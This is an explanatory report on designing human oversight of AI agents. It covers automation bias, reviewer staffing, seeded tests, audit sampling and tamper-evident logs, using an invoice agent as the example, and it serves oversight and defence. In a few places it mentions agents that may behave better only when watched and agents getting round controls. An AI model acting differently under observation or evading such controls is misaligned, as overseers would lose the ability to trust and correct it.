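Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first request of the day, so it may explain some of what rested reviewers miss. In the experiments on AI advice described earlier, participants made few decisions and still overrode wrong advice less than half the time. Solutions Review reports that Wharton School researchers ran experiments with 1,372 participants and coined "cognitive surrender" for the point at which people stop evaluating an AI's output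 and adopt it. The same article cites a survey of a thousand American workers who use AI, in which 17% thought workplace AI was reliable on its own and 70% said its reliability came from people checking it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervision needs deliberate friction to counter this. They propose pre-commitment, in which reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. They also propose reasoning probes, which are questions asked at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They would also require explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step, and perhaps offer the reviewer several options instead of one proposal to accept or reject.

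They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because an explanation can be wrong or can itself anchor the reviewer's judgement. More speculatively, they worry that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired reviewers who approve whatever sounds fluent will teach agents to produce fluent summaries, which will make later reviewers even less careful.

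Many experiments, in several kinds of task, find that people follow wrong advice, but the evidence for ways to prevent this is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into "cognitive forcing functions", interventions that make people think at the moment of decision, but their article is a position paper and reports no trial of such pauses with people approving agents' actions. They also note early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Samir Passi, one of the three, co-wrote the Microsoft interview study, which the article cites several times on how developers behave, so the two works aren't fully independent.

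Not everyone dislikes friction. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at points within a task to a single one at the end. This preference doesn't show how many errors the participants caught.

A company that hasn't run a trial can still calculate how much a pause would have to raise detection to cover its cost. If answering a question takes the reviewer one minute, each pause costs about 33 cents at $20 an hour. In the $50,000 example, the pause would cover that cost by raising her detection rate by less than one percentage point. For a £500 payment to an established account, with one payment in 500 wrong, a minute at £20 an hour would have to raise detection by 33 points. A forced pause is therefore a reasonable bet for changes of bank details but a poor one for small payments, even before counting the delay.

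A question is also harder to answer by habit if the answer can be checked. If the clerk has to type a reason before approving, she may soon type "checked" every time. The approval screen could instead hide the new account number, ask her to ring Harlow Packaging and enter the number the supplier reads out, and only then compare it with the one in the request. This is a form of pre-commitment, since she records her evidence before she sees the agent's version. It would work even when she is tired and inclined to trust the agent, because she can't copy a number that isn't on the screen. The system should also hide the attached invoice until she has answered, since she could find the number there.

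## Setting review load and testing reviewers

A call to Harlow Packaging may take the clerk fifteen minutes, and the agents keep sending requests while she is on the phone. If too many arrive, she has to let them wait or check them less carefully. The company therefore needs to estimate how many requests its agents will send, assign enough reviewers to check them properly, and test whether those reviewers catch the harmful ones.

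### How many reviewers a team needs

Suppose a larger company runs 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, and its risk tiers hold 10% of those actions for approval. That makes 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 200 minutes, which would keep about 3.3 reviewers busy for the full hour.

Four reviewers could keep up, but they would be busy 83% of the time, a share called occupancy. To keep occupancy at 70%, the company needs 3.3 ÷ 0.7 = 4.8 reviewers, so it should hire five.

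Research on operators gives the 70% limit some support. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Those studies didn't involve approving payments, so the figure is a reasonable starting point for clerks and not a measured limit.

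Spare time also keeps the queue short. The table shows the average wait before a reviewer starts on a request, calculated with Erlang's formula on the assumption that requests arrive at random and review times vary widely around two minutes.

| Requests per hour | Occupancy of four reviewers | Average wait | Occupancy of five reviewers | Average wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 83% | 2 min | 67% | 24 s |
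| 110 | 92% | 5 min | 73% | 39 s |
| 115 | 96% | 11 min | 77% | 51 s |
| 118 | 98% | 29 min | 79% | 1 min |

Four reviewers can handle 120 requests an hour. If arrivals rise 18%, from 100 to 118 an hour, the wait becomes about fifteen times as long, because reviewers can clear a backlog only with time they don't need for new requests. At 100 an hour, they have room for 20 more and can clear a burst of ten extra requests in half an hour. At 115, the same burst takes two hours to clear, and another will probably come before then. Three reviewers can handle only 90 an hour, so if 100 arrive each hour, 80 will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day.

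Daily averages can hide a peak. The invoice company holds about 120 payments a day, which take the clerk three hours at ninety seconds each. If half of them arrive between nine and ten, she has ninety minutes of work to do in that hour. The delay doesn't matter if the invoices are due next week, but it does if one request expires at half past nine.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each risk tier and time period. Separate limits matter because some requests take much longer than others. At 70% occupancy, the clerk has 42 minutes of review time an hour, enough for 28 payments or two changes of bank details that each need a fifteen-minute call. A single limit of 28 requests an hour would be far too high on a day when several suppliers changed banks.

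### When requests exceed the limit

Once the load passes the limit, Reid and colleagues want the system to slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. The company can also change its tiers. In the example with four reviewers, any of these changes would bring occupancy down from 83% to 67%:

- slowing every agent from 20 actions an hour to 16
- pausing ten of the 50 agents
- adding a fifth reviewer
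- moving a fifth of the held actions to later review

Pausing agents is usually best for a short peak in review load, because the delay then falls on work that can wait. Adding a reviewer helps on the same day only if that person already knows the job, so the company should train deputies beforehand. Changing the tiers means accepting more risk, so it needs a written reason.

If the company does none of these things, the reviewers may reduce their load themselves by spending 96 seconds on each request instead of two minutes, which also lowers occupancy to 67%. They can do this without anyone's approval, and the shorter queue looks like an improvement. In the earlier example with $50,000 losses, a fall in detection from 50% to 40% would cost $5 per request, or $500 an hour here. The hurried reviews would save 40 minutes of work each hour, worth about $13 at $20 an hour.

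A company may still decide that 96 seconds is enough, but it should test this first. The gateway should start pausing agents automatically when the queue reaches its limit, so that a tired reviewer doesn't have to ask for help.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use an estimate called fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on how long a person can leave a robot alone before it performs too poorly (neglect time) and on the effort of each intervention. If that effort is measured in time, the formula is:

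fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes before it needs an answer, and a reviewer takes two minutes to give one. The fan-out, or the number of agents one reviewer can handle, is 30 ÷ 2 + 1 = 16. After helping one agent, she spends 30 minutes helping the other 15, then returns to the first just as it needs another answer.

This schedule leaves her no idle minute, so 16 is the number of agents at 100% occupancy. At 70%, she could supervise 11.

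The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that the agents take turns. When three of them need help at the same moment, two have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits an average of four minutes for the reviewer, the estimate falls from 16 to 6. Cummings and Mitchell intend even this version as an upper limit, not a prediction.

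In an experiment that measured waiting time, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones through an easier and a harder session. Including the waiting time lowered the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed help caused more of the waiting than queues did, accounting for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

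The 36% fall occurred even with the most automated software, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. A clerk could easily become distracted in the same way by a dashboard that prompts her to rearrange next week's payments.

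Late attention matters most for actions the system has already let through, such as the second payment to Meadow Print.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one operator can handle. It distinguishes how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the fewer robots the operator handles in practice. For example, a clerk who checks every five minutes on agents that could run for thirty wastes much of her attention, while one who leaves them for an hour will find some of them stalled.

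Longer independent runs don't necessarily raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot may run longer alone but need so much more effort to instruct that its operator gains nothing. An agent that works alone for six hours and then needs three hours of review has a fan-out of only 3. Olsen and Goodrich also expect each intervention to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

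In *HELP* (2026), a robotics project, two people typically supervise twelve robots. One stays at a virtual-reality station and takes control of robots that need help. The other watches on site, resets robots and flags the ones in trouble. A predictive model also flags some. This ratio is a working arrangement, not a tested maximum. A similar division of labour could suit a review team, with one person watching the overview while the others answer requests, so that a long phone call doesn't leave the overview unwatched.

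To find its own ratio of agents to reviewers, a company can adapt one of Olsen and Goodrich's methods, which is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving. The company would add agents a few at a time and stop when reviewers start missing more of the planted errors.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have faced a similar problem for decades, because their control rooms can produce more alarms than an operator can read. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account in which Esso investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

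The same article gives the limits in EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide. An operator should get no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. According to Emerson, which sells control systems, EEMUA 191 and two related standards treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

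Each of the five reviewers in the staffing example gets 20 requests an hour, well above either figure. This doesn't prove the load is too high, because a plant operator has to diagnose a changing process while running it, whereas a reviewer gets one request with the relevant facts attached and may have nothing else to do. The limits also aren't experimental findings, since Emerson says they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the standards.

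The standards are more useful on sudden surges. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood" and considers the flood over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two numbers keeps the system from switching back and forth around a single threshold. A gateway could likewise start pausing agents when a reviewer has ten requests waiting and resume them when she has fewer than five.

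During a flood of alarms, an operator may stop using them altogether. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* describes operators who acknowledge alarms without looking at them, as a reviewer might approve requests without reading them. It also cites evidence that a small number of alarm points cause half of all alarms. If one badly written rule produces half of the approval requests, rewriting it could help more than hiring another reviewer.

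*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds a test of whether an alarm should exist. Every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. A request to confirm a new bank account fails this test if the clerk has no way to check the account.

HSE's *Control systems* also reports that engineers typically assume an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A company shouldn't assume a 10% miss rate for its approval requests, because an alarm normally means that something is wrong, while most approval requests are for harmless actions and the reviewer has to find the exception.

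### Measures that mislead when read alone

Reid and colleagues recommend tracking six measures of review. Each has an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age | How long requests have been waiting | It falls when reviewers hurry, and also when old requests expire unanswered. |
| Approvals per hour | How fast reviewers approve requests | A run of easy payments raises it, and a necessary phone call lowers it. |
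| Dwell time | How long a request stays open on the screen | It includes coffee breaks. An expert may spot a duplicate invoice in five seconds. |
| Escalation rate | Share of requests passed to someone else | A high rate can mean care or poor training. A low one can mean skill or fear of bothering the boss. |
| Override rate | Share of proposals the reviewer refuses or changes | It is low if the agent is good, and also if nobody reads the requests. |
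| Seeded-error detection | Share of planted errors the reviewer catches | A reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. It covers only the kinds of error the company planted. |

The measures are more informative together. If queue age and dwell time fall and reviewers catch fewer planted errors, the reviewers are probably rushing. If queue age falls but dwell time and detection of planted errors stay the same, the agents may be sending fewer requests. A rising override rate with steady detection suggests the agent has got worse.

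A low override rate alone isn't a good reason to remove a hold. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks need evidence of where intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may still be needed for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

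Managers should also be careful about rewarding any one of these numbers. A bonus for approvals per hour, for example, would give the clerk a reason to skip the phone call.

### False threats at airports

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with planted threats. Their X-ray systems sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, then record whether the screener finds it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

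The planted threats also give screeners practice. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report one, and without planted threats they would seldom learn whether their decisions were right. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta and colleagues think that frequent feedback could improve detection, but they didn't measure this.

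Fifty-one screeners rated how realistic a sample of 600 images looked, and 34% of the images appeared to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

If screeners can recognise a test, their score will overstate how well they find real threats. They might learn to look for the flaws that give a test away instead of for weapons. The 88% score is uncertain even for airports, so it is a poor forecast for an accounts department, especially because the tasks differ. Screeners are trained and certified to search for known kinds of object, while a clerk has to judge whether an ordinary-looking payment makes sense. The coding testers blocked 13.6% of planted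 commands, which shows how much lower detection can be in other work.

The method should transfer better than the score. An approval request is text and numbers, so the company can easily give a fake one the right format. It is harder to make the fake consistent with everything the clerk might check, such as the supplier's payment history and telephone number.

### Planning seeded tests

The company must make sure that a test can do no harm even if the clerk approves it. The gateway should mark the request as a test, hide the mark from the reviewer, and never pass the action on to the bank or the accounts system. The test must also avoid alarming outsiders. If the clerk rings Harlow Packaging to check a fake change of account, as she should, the supplier will think somebody is trying to rob it. The company could ask a few suppliers to take part, or route the test's telephone number to a colleague.

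The planted errors should vary in kind and difficulty. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* found that screeners were much better at detecting some kinds of threat than others, with homemade bombs among the hardest. A clerk who catches every duplicate invoice may still miss a changed phone number. The company can invent some cases and adapt others from its own errors and near misses. If the right answer to a past case is unclear, Reid and colleagues suggest having somebody judge it with plenty of time and resources, then comparing that judgement with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The difference indicates how much the workload contributes to misses.

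Reviewers should know that the testing programme exists but not when a test will come. Tests should arrive at random times, including late in a shift, because reviewers can get worse at detecting problems as a session goes on. Tests should also go through the same software as real requests. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to recognise them by a missing log entry or a slight delay.

As soon as the reviewer decides, the screen should show her that the request was a test and what was wrong with it. Feedback is most useful while she still remembers her reasoning, and giving it immediately stops her from reporting a fake fraud to the bank. If several reviewers miss the same test, the company should check the display and instructions before retraining anyone.

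Testing reviewers can change how well they perform. A reviewer who handles 160 requests a day, one in 500 of them harmful, would see a harmful one about every three days. Adding one test a day makes the requests she should catch about four times as common, which probably keeps her more alert. Her score therefore reflects her performance while the tests are running, and she may catch fewer harmful requests if they stop.

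The company also needs to measure false alarms. A second person can check a sample of the real requests that reviewers refused, and the company can plant a few harmless requests that look odd, such as one sent from a genuine supplier's new address.

### Catching 30 errors out of 40

If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their measured detection rate is 75%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. If they catch 26 of 40 the next quarter, the drop to 65% could easily be chance. With 300 catches in 400 tests, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 79%.

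Small numbers of tests are especially misleading for individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches all ten of her tests could still have a true detection rate as low as 72%. At one test per reviewer each working day, she would need eight weeks to complete 40 tests, while a team of five would need eight working days. The company can therefore use the team's score to judge its procedures fairly quickly, but it should wait for more tests before judging an individual reviewer.

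The overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose eight of the 40 tests were changes of phone number, and reviewers caught two of those (25%) but 28 of the other 32 (88%). Even with such small samples, this gap is too large to put down to chance, and the company should find out what reviewers see when a phone number changes.

The precision the company needs depends on the decision. In the example with $50,000 losses, a detection rate between 60% and 86% makes each review worth $30 to $43. A review costs $8, so reviewing is worthwhile at either end of the range, and more tests wouldn't change the decision. More tests would be useful if the estimate were close to the break-even rate of 16%.

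These calculations treat the tests as a fair sample of real harmful requests. If the real requests are subtler than the tests, even 4,000 tests would precisely measure only how well reviewers catch the more obvious ones.

### What review costs

The most quoted figure on the cost of human oversight is McKinsey's, cited in Pan's article for The Business Times, that oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. The original report, *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), attributes another 20% to 25% to charges for using the model. McKinsey presents these figures as its own analysis and doesn't explain how it calculated them. They exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the engineers who maintain the agent. McKinsey also notes that tasks such as writing code use the model much more, so oversight would probably be a smaller share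 of the running costs there.

The same article projects that risk and business specialists will review 10% to 20% of runs when a bank takes on new customers. It estimates that agents could cut the cost of opening an account from about $50–150 to about $10–30, even with two to four teams providing oversight. An agent can therefore save money even when human review is its largest running cost.

The invoice company holds 120 payments a day for review, at 50p each, and spends another £5 on a phone call to confirm one change of bank details, for a total of £65. Because reviewers are occupied for only 70% of their paid time, the company actually pays about £93. The model costs 30p per invoice, or £90 a day. Approvals therefore make up about half of the combined cost, not counting later checks on small payments.

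The cost per harmful action stopped is a more useful target for savings than this share, which can rise even when the company spends no more on approvals. If the price of the model halved, for example, approvals would rise to about two-thirds of the running costs. If one held payment in 500 is harmful and the clerk catches half of those, she stops one harmful payment for every thousand she reviews. Each review costs 50p, or about 71p with her spare time included, so at the higher figure each harmful payment she stops costs about £710.

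McKinsey advises companies to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need review and each review is simpler. With better purchase-order data, the company could settle more of the invoice agent's payments by a fixed rule and have fewer to review. But simpler reviews may catch fewer problems, so the company should run the same mix of seeded tests before and after the change.

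## Recording decisions and changing the tiers

If the company moves more of the invoice agent's payments to a looser tier, where a fixed rule settles them, somebody may later ask whether the evidence justified the change. The company can answer only if it recorded what the agent proposed, what the clerk saw, what she decided and how the decision turned out.

### Reviewability and administrative law

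Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) developed the idea of reviewability in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* for automated decisions about people, such as those on welfare, credit or jobs. They call a process reviewable if its technical and organisational records let someone assess the system, its context and its results.

They drew on English administrative law, under which judges reviewing a public body's decision mostly examine how the body reached it rather than its merits. For instance, the body must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. The same approach suits the clerk's decisions. She might ring the right number, approve the new account and still lose money because the supplier's own bookkeeper was dishonest, or she might approve a request without reading it and be lucky. A reviewer can tell from a good record, but not from the outcome alone, whether she decided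 carefully.

Cobbe and colleagues also argue that explaining a model isn't enough, because problems often start in the purpose people gave the system or the assumptions they built into it. Their framework therefore covers the whole process, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. If the invoice agent enters a false account, the worst mistake may have been the decision, months earlier, to let it enter accounts. The company should keep old versions of its tier table, and the reasons for them, alongside its records of daily decisions. The framework is a legal and conceptual argument and doesn't specify which records a particular organisation needs.

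### The record of one decision

For the clerk's decision on Harlow Packaging's bank account, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action proposed | Replace account 00-12-34, 10203040 with 00-56-78, 50607080 |
| Action executed | None |
| Tier and rule | Hold. "Supplier bank details", version 3, in force since 7 October 2026 |
| Agent | Invoice agent 3, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools |
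| Evidence displayed | Saved copy of the approval request. Clerk did not open the agent's explanation. |
| Decided by | The clerk, by name, signed in with her passkey |
| Reason | Three suppliers' requests name the same new account. Harlow denied the change by phone. |
| Time | Proposed Tuesday 09:14, sent to clerk 09:15, refused Wednesday 11:04 |
| Outcome | Old account kept. Head of accounts told of suspected fraud. |

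The proposed and executed actions need separate fields because they can differ. If the clerk corrects a payment from £4,200 to £4,020, a record of only the final payment would omit the agent's mistake and make the agent look more accurate than it is.

The record of a decision should include the rule's version number, because a colleague who investigates in March will find the March rules in the gateway, which may have changed since the decision. It should also include the evidence as it was shown at the time, because a request rebuilt from current data will show what the supplier's record contains in March. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, raises the question of whether a hospital could show what a clinician saw, and which version of the model made the recommendation, six months after the clinician overrode it.

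If a rule made the decision, the record should name the rule that matched. If an automated reviewer made it, the record should include the reviewer's version, its verdict and the material it received. Without that material, nobody could tell whether a mistaken verdict came from poor judgment or missing information.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. The company's procedure requires a phone call, but that doesn't prove the clerk made one. A telephone system entry showing a six-minute call to the number on record is better evidence of the call than a ticked box.

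The outcome of a decision often becomes clear weeks later, when a supplier complains or the bank returns a payment. The system should add the outcome as a new entry linked to the old one, so nobody has to edit the original record.

### Who needs the record

Cobbe and colleagues say recorded information should be accurate, relevant to the people who are owed an account, as detailed as they need, and comprehensible to them. A single display is unlikely to meet all four criteria for every reader.

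The supervisor needs recent decisions grouped by supplier, rule and type of action so she can spot patterns early. An auditor needs the permissions and rule versions in force at the time, and must be able to pick records at random instead of accepting a preselected set. Harlow Packaging, as an outsider, needs much less. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest that an outsider may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. They recommend using the same action identifier in every view. The clerk can then open the exact decision when Harlow quotes its reference number in a complaint.

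A company can keep good logs and still have nobody who will answer that complaint. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They found clear evidence of monitoring traces in 37 documents, but of a way to recover from a wrong action in only two, and of a way to challenge a wrong action in only one. These counts suggest that people who write about agents pay far more attention to recording actions than to correcting them. They don't show how many working systems lack a complaints procedure, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and a company may have a procedure it never describes in public.

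### Protecting the record from alteration

The gateway should write the log entries, and the agent should have no permission to write to the log or delete from it. People whose decisions are in the log shouldn't administer it. An append-only log, like the one in Singapore's SAFR framework, accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

A hash chain can reveal tampering. Each entry includes a digest of the previous entry, so if somebody changes Wednesday's refusal to an approval, that entry's digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *Article 14 at runtime*, another Futurium post, recommends hash chains because they reveal tampering without a trusted third party. However, an administrator who controls the whole log could change Wednesday's entry and recompute every later digest, or delete the last fifty entries and leave a valid shorter chain. If the company sends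 the latest digest to its outside accountants every evening, the digest of a rewritten log won't match their copy.

None of this ensures that an entry is true when it is written. If the clerk falsely records that she rang the supplier, the chain will preserve the false entry.

### Privacy and storage

Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, partly because of the storage required. For the invoice company, storage is a small problem. Its agents take 2,100 actions a day, which produces 525,000 records over a year of 250 working days. If each record is 100 kilobytes, the total is about 53 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Continuous screen recordings of an agent that works through a browser would take far more space.

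How much people can read is a tighter limit. Cobbe and colleagues describe a "transparency paradox", where so much information is available that the reader can't find what matters. The company can keep one line for each look-up (the time, agent, tool call, rule and result) and save the full evidence only for actions it held, flagged or refused.

Privacy also limits record-keeping. An invoice agent's log contains bank accounts, names and the text of emails, so a thief might want it as much as the supplier database. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encrypting records, controlling access to them and logging who opens them. The company should also set a date for deleting each type of record. It can store personal details separately and put only their digest in the hash chain, so that deleting the details doesn't break the chain.

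The log also records how fast the clerk works, when she takes breaks and how often she is wrong. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues which found that record-keeping for accountability can raise fears of surveillance and meet resistance from staff. If the clerk expects her manager to count her pauses, she has a reason to approve requests faster. The company should decide who may use the records to judge individual employees, and tell those employees.

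### What a clean audit sample proves

The records cover only the actions the company examined. To estimate how often the others go wrong, the company needs an audit sample, a random selection of actions that ran without approval.

Each day, the invoice agents send about 300 confirmations of receipt without approval and make about 180 small payments, which comes to roughly 10,000 actions in a month of 21 working days. If an auditor thoroughly checks 300 of these actions and finds nothing harmful, the rate of harm may still be above zero. If 1% of the actions were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a rate of 1% is just about compatible with the clean result.

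In general, if *n* audited actions are all harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Audited actions, all harmless | 95% upper bound | Harmful actions this allows in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A clean sample of 300 is therefore consistent with up to 100 harmful actions a month. The true number may well be zero, but the audit can't show that. If the auditor had found one harmful action in the 300, the upper bound on the rate would be about 1.6%.

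The bound holds only if the auditor recognises every harmful action she checks. If she notices only half of them, 300 clean results give the same assurance as 150 perfect checks, and the bound doubles to about 2%. The company can estimate her detection rate by placing seeded tests among the audited actions.

Combining different types of action also makes the result look better than it is. About 112 of the 300 audited actions would be payments and the rest confirmation emails, which can do little damage. For payments alone, the bound is about 2.6%. The company should therefore draw a separate sample for each type of action whose tier it might change. Each sample has to be random, because the records that are easiest to check may not represent the rest.

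### A procedure for loosening a tier

Suppose the clerk proposes letting payments between £500 and £1,000 to established accounts run without approval. Forty of the 120 payments she reviews each day fall into this band, which comes to 10,000 a year. The company can handle the proposal in five steps.

1. **Name an owner.** The head of accounts decides and answers for the result. The clerk can propose the change but shouldn't approve it, because it would reduce her own workload.
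2. **State a reason that could turn out to be false.** "The agent is doing well" won't do. "At most one in 1,000 of these payments is wrong" will, because at that rate the earlier formula puts the break-even threshold at £1,000 instead of £500.
3. **Check past proposals.** The sample should include payments that the clerk refused or corrected. She stops about half of the wrong ones, so a sample of only the payments that went out would make the agent look about twice as reliable as it is.
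4. **Run a trial with an audit sample.** For four weeks, payments in this band run without approval, up to a daily total, and somebody checks them afterwards.
5. **Prepare a way back.** The old rule stays in the gateway, ready to restore with one command, and covers payments already in the queue. The new rule lapses after the trial unless the owner renews it.

To support the claim in the second step, about 3,000 past proposals in a row would need to have been harmless. If software matches each payment with the supplier's monthly statement, a check might take one minute, so checking all 3,000 would take 50 hours and cost £1,000 at £20 an hour.

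Dropping the hold saves 10,000 reviews a year at 50p each, or £5,000. But if one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the clerk would have caught half of those, the company misses five more wrong payments a year. At an average of £750 each, it loses £3,750 on them. The net saving is £1,250, so gathering the evidence uses up most of the first year's gain. A company with ten times as many payments would save £12,500 a year but need no more than the same 3,000 checks. Small companies may therefore do better to keep some holds than to gather the evidence for dropping them.

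The owner should also decide before the trial what would end it. The trial covers 800 payments. If the claimed error rate of one in 1,000 is correct, stopping at the first wrong payment would end the trial 55% of the time. Stopping at the third reduces this to about 5%. If the true rate is one in 100, stopping at the third would still end the trial about 99% of the time, provided somebody checks all 800 payments. A single payment that shows deliberate fraud should end the trial, because the next one may follow within minutes.

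A payment can look correct until the supplier's statement arrives at the end of the month, so the owner shouldn't judge the trial on the day it finishes.

### Why a good record can't free a change of bank details

The same procedure fails for changes of bank details. The company receives about 250 a year. Suppose a false account costs it £20,000 on average, and a £5 phone call catches 90% of false accounts. The call is worth making if more than about one change in 3,600 is false, since 5 ÷ (0.9 × 20,000) is about 0.00028. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, the company would need about 10,800 changes without a false one, which would take 43 years.

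A year without fraud is weak evidence for giving the agent more freedom. After 250 clean changes, the upper bound on the fraud rate is still about 1.2%. At that rate, the next year would bring three false accounts and a loss of £60,000, whereas the phone calls cost £1,250.

The agent's good record is also only partly relevant, because it measures how well the agent follows its instructions, while the danger depends on who writes to the company. A false account usually begins with a thief's email, and an agent that copies account numbers perfectly will copy the thief's number too.

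A change in the action itself could justify a looser tier. If the bank started to confirm the owner of every new account, or held the first payment for ten days so that the company could recall it, a false account would become less likely or less expensive. The company could then rate the action again.

### A new model, tool or permission

An audit sample describes the agent as it was when the company drew the sample. If a new model replaces the old one in November, October's 300 clean actions are evidence about the old one. They still have some value, because the rules, suppliers and purchase orders haven't changed, but no formula gives the right weight for them. The cautious course is to start counting again. After 50 clean actions with the new model, the upper bound on the error rate is about 6%.

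The company can speed this up by replaying old invoices through the new model in a test environment. Where the new model proposes the same action as the old one, the earlier check still applies, so a person only needs to review the differences. But a replay can't show how the new model would handle kinds of invoice the company hasn't received yet.

Old evidence also becomes weaker when the agent gets a new tool. An agent given a web browser may handle its old actions as well as before, but it can now do things that no earlier sample could have included. Raising the payment limit has a similar effect, because success with payments under £500 doesn't show what thieves will try once the agent can send £1,000 without approval.

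An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone intending it, for instance as its memory fills up. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift, and conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't currently meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The company should keep auditing a smaller sample after the trial ends, since it would otherwise have no way to notice drift.

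### For and against earned autonomy

Loosening tiers as an agent proves reliable is often called earned autonomy. Cheng and colleagues describe four stages, in which an agent first gives recommendations, then plans and works jointly with people, then carries out limited tasks under their review, and finally acts with more freedom within limits the company can audit. They want each step to depend on demonstrated reliability, with monitoring, intervention and rollback in place throughout. The Singapore Consensus report makes a similar recommendation.

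There is a good case for reducing approvals when the evidence supports it. A fixed set of holds wastes reviewers' limited attention on work the agent does well. The prospect of fewer approvals also gives the company a reason to collect evidence. Without an official way to reduce approvals, people find unofficial ones, as many Claude Code users did when they switched off permission checks.

The strongest objection to relaxing oversight because of an agent's good record is that the agent built that record under the oversight being removed. While the clerk reviews every payment, she corrects mistakes before they spread, and a thief knows that someone will check. The agent might also behave better if it can tell that a person will check its work. A trial without approvals answers part of this objection, but a thief may wait until the trial ends.

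Oversight is also easier to loosen than to tighten. Once the payments go through without review, the company gives the clerk other work and she gets out of practice. If the agent fails a year later, the old rule is still in the gateway, but nobody has the time or skill to apply it. The company therefore needs to keep some reviewers trained, which reduces the saving.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate their stages with an email agent but don't test whether companies that follow them have fewer losses. Their stages also apply to an agent as a whole, which seems too coarse. A company could reasonably let an invoice agent send receipts on its own but not change bank accounts. Earned autonomy works best for actions that happen often enough to measure and whose mistakes are easy to repair, and the company should grant it for one type of action at a time.

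### When to tighten a tier at once

Loosening a tier should take weeks, but tightening one should take minutes. Any clerk on duty should be able to do it, while only the owner can loosen the tier again. These events justify it before anyone has finished investigating:

- An action that ran without approval does serious harm, or would have done if somebody hadn't noticed by luck.
- The agent gets round a control, even if no damage follows.
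- Somebody changes the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions.
- The log or the runtime view stops working.
- The company loses a way of undoing the action, for example because the bank shortens its recall period.
- There are signs of an attack, such as three suppliers' requests that name the same new account.
- The number or size of the actions rises far above what the audit sample covered.

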